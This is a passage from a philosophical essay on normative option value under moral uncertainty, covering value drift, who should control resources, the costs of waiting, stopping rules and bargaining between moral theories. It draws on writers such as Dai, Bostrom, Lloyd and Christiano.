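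Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the problem with invented figures. Indifferent people colonise space in one future, and good people in another. On a view focused on suffering, the indifferent future scores −100 and the good one −10. On a more balanced view, they score −5 and +100. If the good people discovered that the first view was right, they would stay at home, raising their score from −10 to zero. The indifferent people would go anyway. If the two futures are equally likely, the option to stay at home raises the average score on the suffering-focused view only from −55 to −50. On the balanced view, the average is 47.5 even without that option.

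In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor argues that people who save humanity first and leave the ethics to later generations will act on a suffering-focused morality "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed", when thoughtful and modest altruists are already in charge. He expects most future suffering to come from events that pass a point of no return, not from policies people adopt after years of reflection. He therefore rejects the claim that a credence of 1% to 20% in more optimistic views is enough to make preventing extinction a top priority. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* quotes Gloor's paper at length.

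Gloor gives option value some weight. He notes that even careful altruists would have some suffering left to prevent, and that they might discover that failing to act causes more of it than we suppose. He also thinks that if people come to value creating happiness after long reflection, the future is probably better by that view's standard than it looks today. He counts these as reasons to protect humanity that become important once someone gives the optimistic views a reasonably large credence.

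Another commenter on the forum post doubts that human control would be enough, because people might reflect for centuries and still accept a risk of enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness. They might also endorse harsh retribution, or value free will so highly that they allow the suffering it causes. This commenter thinks the argument from option value works best when the options are one's own, and doesn't trust humanity to make the choices the commenter would make. Someone with more unusual values should set h lower, even for futures that most people would admire.

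However, extinction might leave suffering in place too. The philosopher David Pearce, whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, argues that only humans or their successors could ever end the cruelties of life in the wild. Without people to release sterile flies, for example, screwworms will go on eating deer alive. Other beings might also colonise space in our absence and treat the powerless worse than we would. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that survivors would relieve about twice as much suffering and other disvalue as they create, but they describe the inputs as wild guesses and the result as an upper bound. People who put suffering first have good reason to doubt that survival has much option value, but much less reason to conclude that extinction would be better.

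### Value drift

Later holders may let the trustee down without being cruel, because their values may change. Value drift is a change in someone's values that doesn't come from learning anything relevant to those values. For example, a charity's directors might lose interest in the poor as they make richer friends, or a country might adopt its conqueror's religion.

Drift is worse than failing to learn. A successor who learns nothing and follows A, the more probable theory, can expect to achieve 54 units with the remaining endowment, while one who is equally likely to drift to A or B can expect only 45.

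Moral attitudes have changed enormously, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that at each stage people tend to think their own values are obviously correct. So people whose values have drifted will usually believe that they have learned something, and their confidence is very weak evidence that they have. The trustee would do better to ask how they changed their minds. A society that gave up slavery because it came to understand the slaves' suffering has a better claim to have learned something than one that gave it up because machines were cheaper.

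Moral philosophy may not protect people from drift either. Dai raised the possibility that there is no philosophical progress outside a few narrow fields, which would make reflecting on values "a random walk through idea space". He believes careful philosophy does more good than harm, but has become less sure because the people he attracts to the subject may be less careful than he had assumed.

True beliefs can also change behaviour for the worse. Suppose a man keeps his promises even when nobody is watching, because he expects God to punish him if he doesn't. A philosopher persuades him that there is no God, and that promises matter because society depends on them. Even if both claims are true, Dai thinks the new reason may motivate the man less than the old one.

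Competition might change values over a longer period. Altruism probably evolved partly as a shortcut to cooperation, since our ancestors couldn't work out when helping a neighbour would benefit them. Better planners could cooperate only when it suited them, so those who cared only about their own power might come to dominate. Paul Christiano, whose view Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe, replies that altruists who plan far ahead will gather power too, because they need it for their projects. Competition would then favour patience, which altruists can have as much as anyone. Brian Tomasik accepts this argument but doubts that very patient altruists would outcompete governments and companies with shorter horizons. If digital minds come to hold power, their values could drift much faster, because the human brain would no longer limit what they could want.

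The trustee could prevent drift by ordering her successors to follow A whatever they discover, but she would then do better to follow A herself today. Waiting is useful only if her successors are free to change their aims for good reasons. She might require them to publish their reasons and wait twenty years before altering the trust's purpose. This would keep some fads from changing the purpose, but it would also delay acting on real discoveries. Somebody would still have to decide which reasons were good.

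Reflection may not help much if it starts from the wrong values. A commenter on the forum post imagines machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips and agree to reflect for a long time first. This would reassure nobody else, because the machines would use the time to decide whether the paperclips should be green or blue, or whether to make staples instead.

### Who should hold the resources?

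Under Dai's principle, people should accumulate resources, but the principle doesn't specify who should own them. Anyone who thinks she would use power better than her rivals can take it as a reason to acquire power before they do. Yudkowsky's plan to build safe AI first had this form.

Such reasoning can lead a country to destroy much of the world's resources. Suppose two countries each control half of them. Each thinks it would use its own share well with probability 0.9, and that its rival would do so with probability 0.5. Using all the resources well is worth 80 and misusing them is worth -100, so each country values sole control at 62 and the present division at 26. If it were sure of winning, it would destroy up to 58% of the world's resources to control the rest. The other country would reason the same way. If they have the same standard of good use, at least one of them is mistaken,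 but it would feel just as confident as if it were right.

Outsiders have reason to distrust such claims. A participant in a discussion with Dai said that after ten thousand years of trying, people still have no lasting way to keep powerful humans aligned with everyone else's interests. A person who is trustworthy when she starts to gather power may have different aims once she has it, and fewer people will then be able to stop her.

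The resources could instead be divided among several holders. Suppose ten independent holders each have an 80% chance of using their share well. On average they will use 80% of the resources well, the same as a single holder with an 80% chance. But the single holder has a 20% chance of misusing everything, while the chance that all ten misuse their shares is about one in ten million. Division helps more if holders who have gone wrong can learn from those who haven't, and less if the holders all read the same philosophers or rely on the same AI system, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

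Dividing an option among several holders is dangerous when one bad or careless holder can ruin things for everyone. Suppose ten laboratories each keep a colony of screwworms after the fly is gone from the wild. If each has a 10% chance of losing its colony within a century, the species will almost certainly survive. But if each also has a 1% chance of letting flies escape, the chance of at least one escape is nearly 10%, compared with 1% for a single laboratory. Similarly, nine countries that agree to leave space alone can't preserve that option if a tenth sends a ship. DiGiovanni adds that if people settle distant stars before reflecting together, the distances may make it very hard to later coordinate on preventing suffering.

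People who hold the options can also fight if their values differ. A reader of Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagined a humanity divided equally between people who prize liberty, people who think rewards must be earned, and people who want pure bliss. Each group might consider a universe filled with another group's ideal worse than extinction. Brauner answered that the groups had much to gain from compromise and would probably prefer it to war. The reader agreed that compromise would be wonderful but wasn't sure any stable arrangement could stop the groups from cheating one another.

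A single authority could enforce a compromise and forbid the ship, but it could also make its own errors permanent. Dai has asked whether a centralised civilisation, on the model of imperial China, would handle long-term existential risks better than competing states that innovate quickly. One worry is that such a government would have a strong incentive to suppress new philosophy for the sake of stability. One participant in the discussion doubted that it would feel threatened by analytic philosophers talking quietly among themselves. Another objected that China spent long periods divided among rival states, and that the picture of unbroken central rule owes a lot to the present government. The comparison is too loose to settle much. But if the rulers tolerated philosophers only while nobody acted on their conclusions, the inquiry would have little option value.

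No single way of distributing options seems best for everything. Having many holders is safer when mistakes stay local, as with most laws and ways of life. But some joint control is needed when one holder could destroy everyone's options, as with a lethal pathogen, and then somebody has to watch the controllers. Dividing options among many holders could still lead to lock-in, since the first owners of space might keep their shares forever.

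### Does Dai's definition answer the objection?

Dai could reply that he doesn't defend the view his critics attack. People who are too foolish or too oppressed to find out what is best lack the ability that his definition requires, so humanity's survival under a permanent tyranny would preserve very little normative option value. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats survival and option value as the same thing.

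How well Dai's definition answers Rozendal's objection depends on what "ability" means. Suppose a dictator controls a galaxy and has excellent advisers. He could discover and do the best thing within a year, but he doesn't care to. In the ordinary sense he is able to do it, just as a rich miser is able to give to charity. On this reading, his empire scores very highly on Dai's definition, and Rozendal's objection applies in full because the dictator lacks the motivation. Bostrom avoids this problem by asking for both power and a tendency to use it wisely.

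Dai could count the will to do the best thing as part of the ability to do it. The dictator's empire would then rightly score badly. But the principle would lose much of its appeal as an interim morality, which was that people who disagree about what is good could still agree on what to preserve. They can agree fairly easily on whether a forest is still standing or a colony of flies is still alive, but less easily on whether a future government would be wise. A minister who thinks species are sacred will trust different successors from one who thinks they are worthless.

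If "the ability to do the best thing" also meant a high chance of actually doing it, preserving normative option value would be close to making the future go well, which hardly anyone opposes. The advice to wait would no longer follow automatically, because someone who expected bad successors could preserve the most value by spending everything now. This definition answers the objection by including how likely successors are to choose well, which is the hardest thing to judge.

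People can make some of these judgements without a theory of value, by asking whether the holders let critics speak, correct mistakes of fact, and leave office when they lose a vote. Whichever theory is true, a government that jails its critics is unlikely to discover that it was wrong, though passing these tests doesn't prove that the holders will find the truth about ethics. It is easier to identify plainly unfit holders than to rank the others. A trustee can use these tests to refuse to leave her money to a tyrant, much as she would under Ngo's rules of thumb, but the tests give her little help in choosing between two decent governments with different ideas of the good.

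## What does waiting cost, and when should it end?

Even a trustee with perfectly reliable successors loses something every year she waits. In the basic example, waiting cost her a tenth of her endowment, and the example assumed that nothing else happened in the meantime. Real delays also leave people in need and make some agreements impossible, and nobody knows in advance how long they will last.

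### Lost starlight

Humanity's largest resource is the energy of the stars, which burn whether or not anyone uses them. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates the loss from leaving that energy unused. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. If advanced computers could perform 10^42 operations per second with the energy of each star, and running a human mind takes 10^17 operations per second, each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10^38 possible lives, or about 10^29 per second. If only biological people count, and each star could support ten billion of them, the loss is still more than ten trillion possible lives per second.

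Bostrom argues that a utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible should always choose safety over speed when the two conflict. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our actions are unlikely to change the date of settlement by more than decades. He calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is one percent of a billion. Later writers have largely followed him in worrying more about failure than delay. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, they mostly use the phrase "astronomical waste" for what we would lose if expansion failed or went badly.

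These figures support Dai's position. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, waiting a century loses one ten-millionth of the endowment. For a trustee who lost that little, about a one-in-seven-million chance of learning the truth would be enough to justify the delay.

Waiting loses far more through the risk of extinction than through leaving the stars unused. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, one year of waiting loses as much expected value as leaving the stars unused for a million years. Ord therefore has good reason to want people to make themselves safe before they begin the long reflection. The calculation assumes that a life in the distant future matters as much as one today. On a theory that values benefits 1% less for each year they are delayed, waiting a century loses 63% of their value.

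### Claims that cannot wait

Bostrom also considers utilitarians who care about everyone who exists now or will exist, but don't regard it as a loss if possible people never exist. If nobody alive today will survive until the stars are settled, what these utilitarians would count as lost in an extinction is about forty years of life per person. Bostrom thinks that is a disaster on roughly the scale of poverty, hunger and disease, so they can't easily decide which to work on. But new medicine might let some living people survive until then, and Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1%. These utilitarians would then want to settle the stars quickly as well as safely, because people who die of old age this decade will miss everything that comes later.

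Suppose that 1% of living people die each year, and that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Someone who cares only about how many people alive today reach the better future should accept a ten-year delay only if it raises that chance above about 88%. A utilitarian who counts all possible lives would accept the same delay if it raised the chance by a millionth of a percentage point.

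Other claims have even stricter deadlines. An innocent prisoner has a claim to be released today, and someone who promised to visit a dying friend can't keep the promise next year. Suppose theory B in the trustee's example holds that her endowment belongs by right to people who are hungry now. Let k be the share of B's value that she could still achieve after waiting. With a 50% chance of learning the truth, waiting is worth:

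54 + 18k

If k is 1, waiting is worth 72, as before. If the hungry people have all died, k is zero, and waiting is worth less than the 60 she gets from following A immediately. She should wait only if more than a third of what B requires would still be possible after waiting.

Under B, the period of hunger might also be a harm of w units, even if she helps later. She avoids this harm only by following B immediately, which is worth 40. When k is 1, waiting is worth 72 − 0.4w, so she should follow B now if w is more than 80, even though she thinks A is more likely.

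In one philosopher's example about rights, a runaway trolley is about to kill two strangers, and you could stop it by pushing a man called George in front of it. You have 90% credence in a theory that forbids this and 10% in one that requires it. If you ask for more time to think, the trolley kills the strangers, so you have in effect chosen to follow the first theory, which may be the right choice.

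Waiting tends to satisfy theories that mainly forbid things, because people who do nothing rarely break a prohibition. It tends to violate theories that require people to give aid, pay debts or free prisoners. A defender of option value can reduce this bias by meeting the most urgent claims right away. Most debts and promises are small enough that she can meet them and still keep plenty in reserve. But she can't keep much in reserve if she follows a theory that requires her to give away nearly everything she owns while anyone is starving.

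### Gains that depend on commitment

Some benefits are available only to people who give up an option. Suppose a neighbouring country will help pay to eradicate the screwworm, but only if the minister guarantees that nobody will ever bring it back. Her guarantee isn't very credible while she keeps a colony and can change her mind. To make it more credible, she could destroy the colony, or place it under joint control so that neither country can release the flies alone.

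Rival moral theories can also gain from binding agreements. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, imagines that each theory a person takes seriously has a representative who controls part of her resources. In one example, she gives two theories equal credence and has 100 units to spend today on projects D or E. She will have another 100 to spend later on E or F. The theories value each unit as follows:

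| Theory | Project D | Project E | Project F |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 10 |

If each representative spends half the money each time as he thinks best, the result is worth 750 on either theory. If they instead put everything into D today and everything into F later, the result is worth 1,100 on either theory. But once today's money has gone to D, the first representative would prefer to spend his later share on E, which would make the result worth 1,150 on his theory and only 700 on the other. The second representative should therefore refuse the deal unless it binds them both.

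Lloyd doesn't think such deals should bind a person who has changed her mind. If she has lost most of her confidence in the first theory, he thinks she should do what would be appropriate if she had always believed what she believes now. He treats new factual evidence in the same way. In another example, one theory gives up its preferred use of today's money in return for a better share of 100 units that have only a 20% chance of arriving. Under the original deal, about 75 of those units would go to the theory's preferred use. If the money arrives, Lloyd recalculates the deal as though everyone had known it would, and that use gets 55 units instead.

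This keeps people free to learn, but it weakens the deal. Nobody would buy fire insurance from a company that could recalculate the terms after the fire. The problem may be tolerable inside one person's head, where the representatives are imaginary and nobody is cheated. It is more serious for a government that has made promises to other people, who may have spent money or taken risks because they trusted those promises. One compromise is a treaty that lasts for thirty years and then needs renewal, so that the parties have something to rely on and later generations can reconsider.

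### A stopping rule

The basic example allowed the trustee to wait only once. Now suppose she can wait as many times as she likes. Each period costs her a tenth of what she has left and reveals the truth with probability q. Let V be the value of waiting until she knows. After one period, she either has the answer and 90 units to spend on it, or is back where she started with nine-tenths of the money:

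V = 90q + 0.9(1 − q)V

Solving for V gives:

V = 90q / (0.1 + 0.9q)

This is more than the 60 she gets by acting now only if q is above one in six.

| Chance of an answer per period | Average wait, in periods | Value of waiting once | Value of waiting until she knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 55.8 | 31.0 |
| 10% | 10 | 57.6 | 47.4 |
| 16.7% (one in six) | 6 | 60 | 60 |
| 20% | 5 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
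| 50% | 2 | 72 | 81.8 |

When the chance of learning the answer in each period is below one in six, continuing to wait makes things worse. If the chance is 10%, a trustee who waits only one period loses 2.4 units compared with acting at once, while one who waits until the answer is known loses almost 13.

If q never changes, a trustee who was right to start waiting never has a reason to stop, because each failure leaves her with less money but the same odds. If q is 20% per period, she has about an 11% chance of still being ignorant after ten periods, when she would have 35% of the endowment left and, by the same reasoning, should keep waiting. An interim strategy can therefore become permanent without anyone making a mistake at any step.

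But nobody knows what q is for questions about value, and a long search without results is evidence that it is low. Suppose the trustee thinks there is a 75% chance that the question is tractable, with a 40% chance of an answer each period, and a 25% chance that nobody can ever answer it. Her chance of an answer in the next period starts at 30%. It falls to about 26% after one failure, 21% after two, and 16% after three. Since 16% is just below one in six, she should then give up and follow A. This plan is worth about 67 units. If she refused to act until she had an answer, she would average only about 59, slightly less than if she had never waited.

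She can also stop waiting before she has a complete answer. With 80% credence in A, she would need a 44% chance of learning the truth to justify another period. At 90%, even a guaranteed answer would only make up for the tenth of her money that waiting costs. It would be much too strict to end the wait only when a method of reflection convinces everyone, though Dai thinks viatopia needs such a method. People who are fairly sure can lose more by waiting for the last doubters than by being wrong.

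A growing endowment creates a different trap. If the trustee's money grows by 5% a year, she can do more good by spending it next year than this year, even after she has learned which theory is true. The same will be true next year, so if she always follows this reasoning, she never helps anyone. She needs some other reason to spend, such as slowing growth, rising prices for the things she wants to buy, or claims that will lapse.

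So she has several reasons to stop waiting. She may already be sure enough, or the theories she still finds plausible may agree about this choice. The chance of learning more may have fallen too low, the option may be about to expire, or her likely successors may be getting worse. Writing these conditions down at the start and setting dates to check them would help, since "not yet" is always an easy answer. She should also check each decision separately, since an option that takes as little to maintain as the laboratory colony can stay open long after she has stopped waiting on the others.

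### Spending without an answer

A trustee who stops waiting still has to decide what to do with the money. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, she puts everything into A, which gives an average of 60 but achieves nothing if B is true.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, recommend dividing the money instead. They start from the view that someone with 60% credence in a theory should normally use 60% of her resources as it recommends. Their example is a donor choosing between deworming pills for distant children and local soup kitchens. She has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming does five times as much good, and 40% in one on which a dollar spent on soup kitchens does five times as much. If she gives d% of her money to deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8d. This is highest when d is 100, so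 under averaging she would give the soup kitchens nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should give them 40%. They note that some large donors already divide their money between moral outlooks in roughly this way.

Splitting resources between moral theories can be absurd. Suppose a donor is evenly torn between a theory on which creating happy people is very good and one on which creating anyone is seriously wrong. If she gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the gifts cancel out. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore let the theories' representatives bargain. If they can't agree, each spends his own share. If both can gain by agreeing, they choose the option that maximises the product of their gains. In the example, the opposing gifts are worth zero on both theories, while giving everything to a malaria charity is worth 3 on each. The product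 is 9, so they agree to fund malaria nets.

This method doesn't need a common scale for comparing theories. If we multiplied all of one theory's scores by ten, every product would rise by the same factor and the best option would be the same. The promise of an infinite reward from a religion in which the donor has almost no faith also can't determine how she spends her whole budget. But if she gives 10% credence to a theory that favours helping people who are starving now, 10% of her money goes to them, however many there are. Lloyd accepts this because he thinks comparisons of stakes between theories are meaningless. Someone who thinks such comparisons sometimes make sense will find it hard to accept.

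The method also has trouble with indivisible choices, such as whether to push George. One version gives each theory a chance of deciding in proportion to its credence, so you would have a 10% chance of pushing him. The three philosophers disagree about whether that is plausible. Under the other version, you take the act most likely to win that lottery, so you would not push him.

The results can also depend on how a person groups her decisions, because theories can trade influence only across choices included in the same bargain. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that the bargain should cover whatever plans she can decide on now. This would mostly exclude choices in the distant future, since nobody today can plan them.

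In the trustee's example, division achieves 60 units if A is true and 40 if B is true. Her average is 52, which is lower than if she followed A, but she is certain to achieve something. Division also reduces the conflict between waiting and urgent claims, because the representative of a theory about present hunger can spend his share today while others save theirs.

Both representatives may want to wait. Lloyd supposes that each is certain his own theory is true, so each expects an oracle to agree with him. In the trustee's case, A's representative then gains from one more period of waiting if q is above one in six, and B's gains if it is above about 7%. Since B's representative has more to gain, he could offer A's part of his share in return for waiting, and such a deal is possible whenever q is above one in nine. So a trustee who bargains may wait in some cases where one who averages would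 not. This extra waiting is suspicious, though, because it depends on both representatives expecting to win everything, and at least one of them must be wrong.

### How much time is there?

All these rules assume that the important decisions can be postponed until people are ready to make them. In an older online discussion with Dai, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought most of them could be. His best guess was that humanity could do the equivalent of many centuries of thinking before it needed the right answers to questions such as how to treat tiny chances of enormous payoffs. He saw no good example of an earlier decision where a philosophical mistake would be disastrous. He worried more about losing control of AI, a problem he thought people could solve without first settling the philosophy.

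Dai asked Christiano how he could know that philosophical mistakes weren't already causing serious harm. Dai's example was that countries had built large nuclear arsenals without adequate safeguards, perhaps partly because they misjudged how much distant strangers and future people matter. Christiano replied that better philosophy would reduce the nuclear danger only very slightly, and that peace and stability would reduce it far more.

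They later tried to quantify the disagreement. Christiano guessed that gaps in the best available understanding of philosophy and values destroy 1% to 2% of the future's value each time the economy doubles in size. He thought the loss from AI risk was 10% to 20%, though he stressed all his figures were "very made up". Dai pointed out that even 1% is substantial if it recurs over tens of doublings. After thirty doublings, a loss of 1% each time would leave 74% of the value, and a loss of 2% would leave 55%.

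Dai also thought that uncertainty about a single question, how to divide resources between saving, consumption and helping others, might already be causing a loss of more than 10%. If people with good values save too little, people with worse values may end up controlling more of the universe. He expected that learning his true values would change his own allocation by at least a tenth. Christiano found a loss of that size implausible, because the right allocation depends on much besides philosophy and is only one of many things that affect the future. Another participant noted that changing an allocation by 10% needn't improve the outcome by 10%. For example, moving a tenth of one's donations from a good charity to a slightly better one improves the outcome very little.

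Dai's figure is therefore weakly supported, but nobody can postpone the choice in his example, because everyone who has money saves some fraction of it this year, even if the fraction is zero. Christiano measured his centuries by how much thinking people and machines would do, and he agreed that the problem could arrive quickly in calendar time. If AI sped up technology more than it sped up philosophy, he expected a further loss of 1% to 2%. Dai feared something worse, that people would use the new technology to make their present mistakes permanent before most people had a chance to notice them.
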